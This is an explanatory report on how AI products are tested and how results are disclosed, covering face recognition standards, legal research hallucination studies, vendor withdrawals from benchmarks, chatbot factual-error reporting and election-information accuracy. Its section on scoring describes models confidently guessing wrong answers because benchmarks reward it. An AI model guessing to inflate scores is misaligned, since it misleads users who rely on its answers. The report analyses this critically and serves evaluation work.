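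In December 2019 NIST published a study of recognition itself, covering nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers and using more than 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. When the software compared one photograph with another, false match rates for Asian and African-American faces were commonly 10 to 100 times as high as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. If a threshold produces one false match in 100,000 comparisons of white faces, a hundredfold difference means one in 1,000 for another group. Because the algorithms varied so much, a buyer needs figures for the particular product rather than an industry average.

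Amazon's software was not in the study. The company said Rekognition ran as a cloud service and could not be packaged for testing elsewhere. This was a real obstacle, because NIST required software that it could run on its own computers. But it could be overcome, since Microsoft also sold face recognition as a cloud service and did submit software.

Amazon stopped selling Rekognition to police in June 2020, at first for a year and later indefinitely. IBM left the face recognition market, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until a national law regulated the technology. All three acted during the protests over racial equality that summer. Campaigners had cited *Gender Shades* in letters to Amazon and to government agencies, so the audits probably contributed, but the timing suggests the protests mattered more than any new test result.

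### A test score as a condition of use

Police forces can refuse to buy face recognition software that NIST has not tested, and legislatures can forbid them to buy it. In 2021 Virginia barred local and campus police from using face recognition unless a law expressly authorised it. A 2022 law authorised it under conditions, and Virginia became the first state to require NIST testing of police systems, according to the Security Industry Association's *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022).

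The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* required the software to achieve at least 98% true positives on one or more relevant sets of photographs in a NIST report, with "minimal performance variations" between demographic groups. It also required vendors to supply new NIST results every year.

*Virginia's Facial Recognition Technology Bill Gives Local Law Enforcement Too Much Leeway* criticised the law for accepting a good result on a single set of photographs. The state's purchasing office was stricter in practice. Its *DPS Directive* (Virginia Department of General Services, 2025) required a score of 98% on at least five sets in NIST's one-to-one test, or on three in its search test. It listed the approved algorithms by version number and required police to confirm with the vendor that they were using the listed version.

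The 98% figure is less demanding than it sounds. Iris ID's software missed only 1.08% of true matches in its best category, so at least 112 algorithms would have passed there. It is also an average across everyone tested. If 90% of the people in a test belong to one group, software can reach 98% by recognising 99% of that group and only 89% of everyone else. The law's condition about demographic groups was meant to prevent this, but it set no number. The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), an official briefing for police and prosecutors, misstates the rule as 98% "across all demographic groups".

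A more serious weakness is that software could pass this test with a high rate of false matches, the errors that can lead police to an innocent person, because true positives do not measure them. For searches, the purchasing office counted how often the right person came first in the results with the threshold set to zero. At that setting the software always proposes somebody, even if the person police are looking for is not in the database. The measure makes some sense for investigators who check every suggestion, and Virginia did not let police use a match to justify a warrant.

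Virginia's experience provides little evidence of whether the standard improved police work, because police hardly used the technology. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) found that no department had reported using it in 2023 or 2024, but in a survey, three of 154 departments said they had used it. Two had withheld their reports because of continuing investigations, and one did not know it had to report. Most of the others had never considered the technology, usually for lack of money or for no particular reason. Only eight cited the state's policy or reporting rules.

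The 2022 law expired on 1 July 2026. For campus police, the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* has returned to the earlier ban on any use without express authorisation and no longer includes the NIST requirement.

Washington State's *Performance differences across subpopulations* (Revised Code of Washington, 2020) requires state and local agencies that use face recognition to make the vendor give independent testers technical access. The law sets no minimum score, but if the testers find material unfair differences between groups, the vendor has 90 days to develop and implement a plan to reduce them. Access through the vendor's own cloud interface is enough, so running the software in the cloud doesn't exempt a vendor from testing. The testers must give the vendor their data and methods so that it can reproduce the results. The vendor can then check for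 mistakes, but it can also tune its product to that particular test.

Access is of little use unless someone runs a test. The Revised Code of Washington's *Testing* (2020) partly deals with this by requiring agencies to test the software in operational conditions before using it for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people. An agency that follows this rule learns how the software performs with its own cameras and staff, which Virginia's minimum score could not show.

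### From the laboratory to the street

A NIST result applies only to the version the developer submitted. The Virginia State Police (2024) reported that their vendor's algorithms "are automatically updated during routine system maintenance", so the force could have been using a version NIST had never tested. The force described NIST's periodic tests as its quality assurance, but NIST had not tested the force's own installation. The force also linked to NIST's results for one-to-one comparison, although police usually search a whole database.

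The test photographs also differ from those that police often have. NIST's 2018 search test, reported in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018), mainly used 26.6 million "reasonably well controlled" portraits, with three smaller sets of less controlled photographs. A street camera may catch someone in shadow, looking down at a phone, rather than the still, well-lit face of a mugshot.

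The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the NEC software that police in London and South Wales use to scan crowds, and published the results in 2023. Volunteers on a watchlist walked past the cameras during real operations. At the recommended setting, the software recognised 89% of them and missed 11%, whereas NEC's software missed 0.15% in NIST's 2024 test. Camera conditions don't explain the whole gap, because the software versions and settings also differed. With 10,000 people on the watchlist, about one passer-by in 6,000 set off a false alert. The laboratory found no significant difference between ethnic groups at this setting, but at lower thresholds the software produced more false alerts for Black people.

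The laboratory later tested different software, which British police use to search the national database for people in stored images. The Home Office released the results in December 2025. The false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The *Guardian* reported that month that police leaders had already raised the threshold for a match in response to the problem. The share of searches that produced a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the leaders reversed the decision a month after making it.

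## Legal research software: outside tests and absent vendors

By October 2025 there were more than 370 reported instances worldwide of lawyers filing AI-assisted court papers with invented citations or wrong legal analysis, according to Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), a test of legal research software. Legal database companies offered AI tools that they said would avoid the problem. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Its main rival, Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, claimed to avoid hallucinations by relying on trusted content, and one of its executives said its method reduced them "to nearly zero". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, point out that neither company published evidence for these claims.

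Both companies based their promises on retrieval-augmented generation. A chatbot without it answers from what it learned in training. With it, the software first searches a database for documents that seem relevant to the question, then passes them and the question to a language model, which uses the documents to write its answer. For example, if a user asks for the year of a famous judgment, the model can take the date from the case record instead of relying on its training.

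Either step can fail. The search usually retrieves text that resembles the question, but a passage with the right words may come from the wrong state or from a case that a later court overruled. The model can also misread a relevant document, for example by taking one side's argument for the court's ruling. When the researchers asked the LexisNexis tool for notable opinions by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, it cited a real case that a different judge had decided. The citation was "hallucination-free" in the narrow sense that it linked to a genuine document.

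### The Stanford study

Magesh and colleagues, most at Stanford University, put 202 legal questions to the vendors' tools. They registered the questions publicly in March 2024, before the tests, so that nobody could suspect them of picking the ones that produced errors. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam practice papers. 70 concerned law that had changed or that differed between courts, 30 were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

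The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. They counted refusals as incomplete, along with correct answers that had no citation. They graded the answers by hand, and a second grader who had not seen their grades agreed with 85% of them in a sample of 48. The last column of the table leaves out incomplete answers and is calculated from the other columns.

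| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI (LexisNexis) | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI and Lexis+ AI hallucinated on similar shares of questions, but Ask Practical Law AI left most questions without a complete answer, and nearly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination. With 202 questions, the true hallucination rate could be from about 12% to 23% for Lexis+ AI and from about 27% to 40% for the Westlaw tool, so the difference between them is probably real. Part of that difference may come from length, since the Westlaw tool's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer answer has more statements that can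 be wrong.

Many of the errors would be hard for a busy lawyer to notice. The Westlaw tool described several rulings as the opposite of what the court had decided. One answer described the Nebraska Supreme Court as reversing the US Supreme Court on a matter of federal law, which is impossible. A lawyer who only checked that the cited cases existed would have missed these mistakes.

The researchers deliberately chose difficult questions and do not present their figures as the error rate in everyday use, which only the vendors could calculate. They were testing the claim that retrieval had solved the problem, and a substantial error rate on ordinary bar-exam questions is enough to refute that claim.

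Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool, so the first version of the study covered only Ask Practical Law AI. That tool searches articles by the company's own lawyers and has no direct access to cases and statutes, which explains many of its incomplete answers and made it a poor substitute for the Westlaw tool. The company granted access after the researchers released their first results. The researchers ran the same questions on the Westlaw tool in May 2024 and published a revised version. The Westlaw tool gave twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated about twice as often. The first version had therefore been unfair to Thomson Reuters about how useful its software was, but not about how often it hallucinated.

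LexisNexis released a new version of its tool after the tests. The company said its promise was "not perfection", only that all linked citations were free of hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues observe that a tool could meet that standard by linking to the same famous case in every answer.

Some in the industry thought the questions were contrived to trick the software, according to Legal IT Insider's *Harvey and CoCounsel receive top scores in first major industry GenAI benchmarking*. The results don't fit that criticism well, because the tools were most accurate on questions with a false premise, the type that most resembles a trick. Legal IT Insider also objected that the researchers had tested the products without the vendors' consent or an official licence. But given Thomson Reuters' three refusals, a study that waited for consent might not have covered the Westlaw tool.

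### Vals AI and the right to withdraw

Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems, asked vendors for consent. Its co-founder Rayan Krishnan told Legal IT Insider that the Stanford study had left many law firms confused about how to use the technology. For its first study, in February 2025, Vals AI collected more than 500 sample questions and model answers from law firms. It used an AI model to mark the responses because a person would have needed over 400 hours. For comparison, lawyers who did not know they were part of a study answered the same questions.

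Each vendor chose which of seven tasks to enter and could withdraw from any before publication. Legal IT Insider reported that vendors could withdraw after seeing their results, but that Vals would disclose it. The table gives the scores in per cent. Redlining means proposing changes to a contract, and EDGAR is the US database of company filings.

| Task | Lawyers | CoCounsel (Thomson Reuters) | Vincent AI (vLex) | Harvey | Oliver (Vecflow) | Lexis+ AI |
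|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extraction | 71.1 | 73.2 | 69.2 | 75.1 | 64.0 | withdrew |
| Questions about documents | 70.1 | 89.6 | 72.7 | 94.8 | 74.0 | withdrew |
| Summaries | 50.3 | 77.2 | 58.9 | 72.1 | 62.4 | withdrew |
| Redlining | 79.7 | – | 53.6 | 65.0 | – | – |
| Transcript analysis | 53.7 | – | 64.8 | 77.8 | – | – |
| Chronologies | 80.2 | 78.0 | withdrew | 80.2 | 66.9 | – |
| EDGAR research | 70.1 | – | – | withdrew | 55.2 | – |

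Vendors withdrew five of their 25 entries. LexisNexis withdrew after Vals had written the report, saying that a major upgrade to Lexis+ AI had made the results "out-of-date and inaccurate". Legal IT Insider predicted that people would take the withdrawal, "rightly or wrongly", as a sign of bad results. The upgrade was a better reason to publish a newer score next to the old one than to publish none, since the other vendors' products were changing too.

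Even without withdrawals, letting vendors choose their tasks makes their averages misleading. CoCounsel entered four tasks and averaged 79.5%. Harvey averaged 80.6% on the same four but 77.5% across all six it entered, partly because those included redlining, where the software did badly.

The second study, in October 2025, covered legal research itself, the task on which the Stanford researchers had found so many errors. Vals put 200 questions from law firms to each product in July, and lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing which product they came from. Accuracy made up half of the overall score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and presentation 10%. The products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%.

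Legal Tech Monitor reports accuracy scores of 81% for Counsel Stack, 80% for Alexi, 79% for Midpage and 71% for the lawyers. ChatGPT, which is not a specialist legal product, also scored 80%. The test had 200 questions, so differences of a point or two between products mean little. ChatGPT scored lower on its sources, at 70% against an average of 76% for the legal products. Markers could give partial credit, so an accuracy score of 80% doesn't mean that a fifth of the answers were wrong, and the scores aren't directly comparable with the Stanford hallucination rates.

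The three largest legal research platforms were missing from the October report. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis told Legal Tech Monitor that they had not opted in, but gave no reason. vLex had agreed to take part and then withdrew, saying the test was not designed for enterprise AI tools. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one big vendor had taken the test and then asked Vals not to publish its results. That vendor may have been vLex. Vals AI wrote only that vendors who had signed up for legal research in the first study later "chose not to be included", without naming them. Buyers could at least see in February who had left and from which task, but those who relied on the October report couldn't tell a vendor with a bad score from one that had never taken the test.

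Letting vendors withdraw raises the average published score, even when all the products are equally good. Suppose ten products would each get 75% of questions right in the long run, and each takes a test of 200 questions. Their scores will typically differ from 75% by about three points in either direction by chance. If every vendor that scores below 75% withdraws, about five will remain, and their scores will average about 77.4%, which overstates their long-run accuracy by 2.4 points.

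When products differ in quality, the bias is larger. Suppose five products score 60, 70, 75, 80 and 85%, an average of 74%. If the worst two withdraw, the average rises to 80%. The product with 75% also drops from third of five to last of three, so its maker now has a reason to leave as well. This reverses the unravelling argument, because vendors leave from the bottom of the ranking unless buyers think worse of them for being absent. The comparison with lawyers is also biased, because the lawyers could not withdraw. The October result shows that four products whose makers agreed to publication beat a group of lawyers, but the products most lawyers use might not have done so.

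Vals might have had few participants without this right. Krishnan called persuading everyone to take part in the first study a "diplomatic mission", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025). NIST doesn't need such a right in its face recognition tests because vendors want to take part. Vals also disclosed that at least one participant in each study was its customer, which gives it another reason to keep vendors happy.

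The vendors who stayed away could reasonably argue that the test did not suit their products. Vals sent each question as a single prompt, allowed no follow-up questions, and used none of the workflows that vendors build for particular jobs. All the products struggled with a question about the law of all 50 states, and Vals expected a purpose-built workflow to do much better. A product whose main strength lies in such workflows would have looked worse than it was. But the big platforms also sell answers to plain research questions, and Artificial Lawyer argued that a legal research company should do well on a legal research test. It suspected that the large brands had more to lose, since scoring even one point below a start-up would be embarrassing. Vendors have also complained about the months between a test and its publication, though that delay affects everyone who takes part.

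The start-ups had much more to gain. Alexi (2025) advertised its result on the day the report came out and added that many well-known legal technology companies had chosen not to participate.

### The vendors' own benchmarks

In 2026, two of the large vendors published their own tests. Harvey, a legal AI company worth $11 billion, released its Legal Agent Benchmark in May. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 assignments of the kind a partner might give a junior lawyer, such as reviewing the contracts of a company that a client wants to buy. Each assignment has a checklist of about 60 items on average, and the software passes only if it gets every item right. Grupen and colleagues reason that a report that finds eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because either of the two it missed could sink the deal.

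Harvey put the test code and some of the tasks online, so outsiders can run the benchmark. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) gives July results for 28 general-purpose models on 120 unpublished tasks. The best, Claude Fable 5, got 93.6% of checklist items right but completed only 14.2% of tasks without a mistake, and 13 models completed none. A model with 93.6% of items right would complete only about 2% of 60-item tasks if its mistakes were spread evenly and independently, so the mistakes must cluster in the harder tasks. Vals AI later ran the benchmark with a different set-up, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first with 27.08%. Neither ranking covers the products that law firms buy from Harvey, Thomson Reuters or LexisNexis.

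Thomson Reuters used Harvey's benchmark to promote its own language model, Thomson. Hron and Schwarz (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model That Now Ranks Among the World's Best*, reported a score of 0.857 for Thomson and 0.869 for Claude Opus 4.8. They did not say what the score measures. Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8 got 91.1% of checklist items right and completed 7.5% of tasks, so 0.857 is almost certainly closer to a share of checklist items than of tasks completed. A law firm that knew Harvey's pass rule could easily take the score to mean that Thomson completes 86% of assignments.

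The company's comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Thomson beat on this benchmark, has another weakness. According to a note under the results, GPT-5.5 ran without its reasoning mode, while Thomson had extra computing time to work out its answers. An independent tester would have had no reason to put one competitor at a disadvantage.

In August 2026, Thomson Reuters also described results from CoCoBench, a benchmark that its own legal editors helped write. In *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, Alexander (2026) reported that attorneys had reviewed the company's CoCounsel Legal product on 50 tasks, each requiring about six hours of a lawyer's time. The attorneys preferred its answer to the expert-written one on nearly 40% of the tasks. Alexander gave no error rate or competitor's score, so a buyer can't tell how often the other answers contained serious mistakes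 or whether a rival would have done better.

Alexander concedes a central point of the Stanford study when he warns that a real citation that doesn't support the claim can be more dangerous than an invented case, because everything about it looks right. In 2024, a Thomson Reuters executive seemed to use "hallucination" only for invented cases and statutes. The company now tests for the kind of error that Magesh and colleagues counted against it, but it has not published how often its product makes that error.

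### What law firms and courts ask for

LawNext (2026) suggests that a law firm could ask every vendor for its score on the parts of Harvey's benchmark that match the firm's own work. Vendors would then report results on a competitor's test, for which Harvey decided what counts as good legal work. Krishnan expected firms to look for some independent checks before trying a product. Some large firms do their own testing. Paul Weiss, which has annual revenue of over $2 billion, evaluated Harvey but published no figures, so smaller firms learned little from it.

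Courts and bar associations have mostly put the burden of managing AI's risks on lawyers. By May 2024, more than 25 US federal judges had ordered lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI. The New York and California bar associations tell lawyers to understand the risks of their tools, but this guidance doesn't require vendors to publish error rates. Without a published error rate, a careful lawyer has to check every citation by hand, which takes up much of the time the software was supposed to save.

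## General-purpose chatbots: who publishes their errors

ChatGPT was about as accurate as the specialist products in the October 2025 test of legal research software, but it also answers questions on almost any other subject. Its maker can't give a single error rate because the rate depends on what people ask. A developer can, however, describe a set of questions and report how often its model got the facts wrong on them. The natural place to do so is the system card or model card, a document about a model's design and testing that the developer publishes when it releases the model. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists dozens of them, including one for Gemini 4 Argon from October 2026.

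### Three developers, three ways of counting

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published results on factual error, but they measured different things.

| Developer and model | What the developer measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.2 Thinking (December 2025) | False claims, as a share of all claims | 0.8% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.2 Thinking (December 2025) | Answers with at least one major error | 5.8% |
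| Google, Gemini 3 Pro (December 2025) | Average accuracy on four kinds of factual test | 68.8% |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Right answers offset by wrong ones, on factual questions without reference material | Slightly below Mythos 5 |

OpenAI's two figures are for the same model, but one is seven times the other because an answer usually contains several claims. If every answer contained ten claims, each with an independent 0.8% chance of being false, 7.7% of answers would contain at least one false claim. A customer who reads only "0.8%" could easily expect fewer than one answer in a hundred to contain a false claim.

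The size of OpenAI's improvement also depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. AIgazine reports that hallucinations fell by roughly 30 to 40%. The share of answers with a major error fell by about a third from GPT-5.1's 8.8%, but only by about a fifth from the original GPT-5's 7.3%.

OpenAI used prompts that resembled ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and an AI model with web access marked the answers. Google's test was harder. According to The Decoder, Gemini 3 Pro got 83.8% on questions where it could use a search tool and 76.4% on questions it had to answer from memory, but only 46.1% on questions about images. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), Google's paper on the benchmark, gives a score of 69.0% on the remaining part, which tested whether answers stuck to a document the user supplied. So Google's overall score of 68.8% doesn't mean its model makes far more mistakes than OpenAI's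 in everyday use.

Gemini 3 Pro came first on the benchmark, which gave Google a reason to publish the results. Buyers could still see from them that the best model tested had failed on nearly a third of the material. The Gemini 3 Pro model card was less informative, mentioning hallucinations once, as a general limitation of such models. Google's newer cards also leave some basic information to older ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) refers readers to the Gemini 3.7 Flash card for the model's architecture, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) refers them to the Gemini 3 Flash card for its training data.

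System cards also cover more than factual error, including whether a model helps with crimes or tries to evade its developer's controls. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. It added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The same caution applies to factual errors, as the rule of three shows.

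### The Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored developers since 2023 on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. It gives credit for disclosure whatever the result, so a company doesn't lose points for publishing a high error rate.

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the second edition of the index, scored the 14 developers that submitted reports, out of 19 asked. The average score was 58 out of 100, up from 37 in the first edition, with gains of six or seven points in each of the index's three areas. Companies also disclosed information they had never published before. This suggests that public scoring can make companies more open, although the average leaves out the five developers that sent no report.

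The average then fell to about 40 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Part of the drop may come from changes to the index, which added new indicators and companies, including Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. xAI scored 14, joint last with the image-generation company Midjourney, while IBM scored 95. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have little to gain from a very high one. Under the unravelling argument, the other companies should follow the most open one, but they have not followed IBM.

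### Why guessing pays

A developer that publishes its test scores may still be encouraging errors by the way it scores answers. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students in a hard exam, who guess because a blank answer earns nothing. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

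Suppose two models get the same 100 questions. Model A always gives an answer, while Model B indicates when it is uncertain.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 52 |
| Wrong | 40 | 8 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 40 |
| Score with no penalty | 60 | 52 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs one point | 20 | 44 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 40% | 8% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions attempted | 40% | 13% |
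| Wrong answers as a share of questions it didn't get right | 100% | 17% |

Model A scores higher under the usual scoring, but Model B scores much higher when each wrong answer loses a point. Model A has eight more right answers and 32 more wrong ones, so any penalty above a quarter of a point reverses the ranking. The last three rows are all possible definitions of a "hallucination rate", so Model B's maker could honestly advertise 8% while a critic reported 17%.

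The penalty also determines how confident a model should be before it answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses k points, a model with a probability p of being right has an expected score of p − k(1 − p) from answering. This is better than the zero points for "I don't know" only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). The model should therefore answer when p is above 50% if the penalty is one point, and above 90% if it is nine points. Without a penalty, it should always guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same argument and adds that training can reinforce guessing if it rewards long, confident answers.

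The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use. Someone who wants ideas for a quiz loses little from a wrong answer, but a voter who gets the wrong deadline may miss the chance to vote. Kalai and colleagues want the field to change how it scores its main benchmarks instead of adding more tests for hallucination. They argue that developers compete on the main leaderboards, so one extra test that rewards caution would have little influence beside many that punish it.

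Better scoring would not eliminate the errors. Kalai and colleagues trace them to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a huge amount of text. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern, so the model can't distinguish the true date from a plausible false one and will sometimes produce a false one. A penalty for errors can only train the model to withhold answers that are likely to be wrong, and this works only if the model can estimate that likelihood.

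Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower than Mythos 5's, but it would have been higher if Anthropic had counted only right answers.

### A benchmark with a penalty

Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark that penalises guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes the benchmark's 6,000 questions, which cover subjects including law, health and software engineering. The models answer from memory. Each model's index score is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, so it can range from −100 to 100, and declining to answer leaves it unchanged.

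When the benchmark came out in November 2025, only three leading models scored above zero. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored zero and beaten all the others, so the index is a poor guide to which model is most useful. It does show how often most models guessed wrong.

xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 both got 39% of the questions right, the highest accuracy of any model. Of the 61% it didn't get right, Grok 4 answered 64% wrongly and declined or only partly answered the rest. Its wrong answers therefore made up about 39% of the whole test, and its index was close to zero. GPT-5 answered 81% of its remaining questions wrongly, or about 49% of the test, for an index of about −10. On an ordinary leaderboard the two would have tied.

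Artificial Analysis calls the 64% and 81% "hallucination rates", a name that is easy to misunderstand. VICE explained that the 91% rate for Google's Gemini 3 Flash meant the model made up an answer to 91% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, not that 91% of all its answers were false. The same model had the highest accuracy of any that Artificial Analysis had tested. A cautious buyer might prefer a less accurate model that more often declines to answer instead of making something up, particularly if the buyer's software can pass unanswered questions to a search engine or a person.

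Developers have some fair objections to the index. Many people use chatbots with web search, which should prevent some of these errors. The scoring also treats "I think it was 1987, but I'm not sure" the same as a flat statement, although a reader would take it less seriously. But neither objection explains why GPT-5 guessed so much more than Grok 4 under the same conditions.

Safety measures can also make a model's test scores hard to interpret. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refuses some requests on sensitive subjects, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the two models together scored 93.18% when Vals AI tested them on a set of graduate-level science questions. When Vals counted each refusal as a failure, the score fell to 55.56%, so Fable 5 had refused at least 37% of the questions. The choice made almost no difference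 to Vals's overall index, where the scores were 75.14% and 74.92%. A laboratory that wants to use the model for science would therefore learn little from the overall score.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

In November 2026, Google researchers published a test of questions that most people can answer in about a minute (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*). One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 136 questions, each in four slightly different versions, for a total of 544 prompts. The researchers gave every prompt six times to each of 18 models.

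The usual measure is the share of tries that a model gets right. The researchers' stricter measure is the chance that it would get all four versions of a question right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. A single mistake can therefore lower a model's score sharply. Suppose a model tries each version six times and makes one mistake in total. It has answered 23 of 24 tries correctly, or 96%. But for the version with the mistake, only 5 of the 15 possible ways to pick four tries contain no mistake, so the model's reliability score for the whole question is 33%.

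The five best models got 96% to 98% of single tries right. On the stricter measure they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Each model could solve every question at least once, so their mistakes came from inconsistency. If mistakes on 3% of tries had been independent, the stricter score would have been about 61%, so the mistakes must have clustered in certain questions. Pictures accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

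The researchers kept only prompts that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed, so these figures don't give the error rate on ordinary easy questions. They also don't show that people are more reliable than the models. Four people tried the original version of each question, and the researchers kept only the questions that at least three got right. Even then, people were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models on a single try. The researchers didn't ask the same person a question repeatedly or in several versions, so there is no human figure to compare with the 85.8%.

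Google had an interest in the outcome, since its own models were among those tested and one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, marked the answers. The researchers checked the marking with a competitor's model, Claude Fable 5.2, which classed only 3% of the answers marked wrong as possibly acceptable. They also kept 432 of the prompts private.

### News and elections

People also ask chatbots about current events, where an answer that was right last month may now be wrong. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers to questions about the news. The answers came from ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with the sources, and major inaccuracies in 20%.

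Forum AI, a company, ran a similar test in the United States in 2026, with more than 3,100 questions for ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and that 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The 36% is more useful for someone who wants to know how often the chatbots were wrong, because most of the answers in the 90% can't have failed on factual errors, and judging bias is more subjective than checking a date.

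Campbell Brown, who runs Forum AI and used to manage Meta's partnerships with news publishers, hoped the results would make developers work as hard on news as on mathematics and coding. Anthropic replied that it would welcome reviewing the underlying data, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). That request is reasonable because a developer needs to see the errors to fix or dispute them.

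Voting rules are a particularly hard subject for chatbots. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by ISD, a research organisation that studies online disinformation, notes that these rules differ between states and often between counties, and can change from one election to the next. In September, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported on a study that found nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers were incomplete or outdated.

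Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) covers a later, larger test of seven services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The non-profit commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to ask them about 63 closely fought races, using the exact wording of popular Google searches. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact. The testers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

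Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten. The announcement gives no rates for the other four services, but if all seven answered the same number of questions, those four would have averaged about 7%. It also omits the number of voting answers in the sample, so readers can't work out a margin of error. Still, the gap between one in three and about 7% is large enough to matter to anyone choosing a chatbot, and no developer's own figures would have revealed it.

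Some services avoided errors by not answering. When the voting questions were asked in Spanish, 32% of responses were refusals, error messages or blank, compared with 14% in English. Page Gardner, who founded the non-profit, said that AI systems that can't get simple facts straight "should not be in the business of providing them". A refusal is better for a voter than a wrong date, and one that refers the voter to the local election office is better still. Counting only errors doesn't distinguish such a useful refusal from an error message.

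Anthropic had tested its own models earlier in the year with more than 600 prompts about the midterms, made up of over 200 questions in three variations each, to see whether the prompts triggered a web search. This was sensible to check because a model without search can't know about a rule that changed after its training. For the same reason, an outside tester's results may depend on whether search was on. But a model can search and still repeat an outdated page, so the test doesn't measure the error rate. Anthropic's other safeguards included a banner that directed users to TurboVote, a nonpartisan source of voting information, but the banner helps only voters who follow it instead of relying on the model's answer.

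These errors matter more as an election approaches. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.51% of US conversations on the company's consumer app were about elections or voting. On Election Day the share was more than 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), which also concluded that the company's safeguards had pointed people to reliable sources.

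## Hospital AI: vendors' figures, a federal label and its removal

Chatbot developers publish at least some of their test results, so outsiders can question them. A hospital often gets a vendor's accuracy figures from sales material or private documentation, and uses the product on patients the vendor never tested it on. Outsiders examined such figures in two American cases, when university researchers tested an alert for a dangerous illness and when a state attorney general investigated an advertised error rate. In January 2025 the US government began requiring a standard set of facts about many AI tools in hospitals' record systems, but in October 2026 it decided to drop the requirement.

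### Epic's sepsis alert

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can kill a patient quickly, so doctors try to give antibiotics early. Epic Systems, the largest supplier of medical-records software to US hospitals, offers a tool that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hospitals can choose a score at which the tool alerts staff. Hundreds of hospitals were using the tool by 2021, but outsiders had published little about how well it worked.

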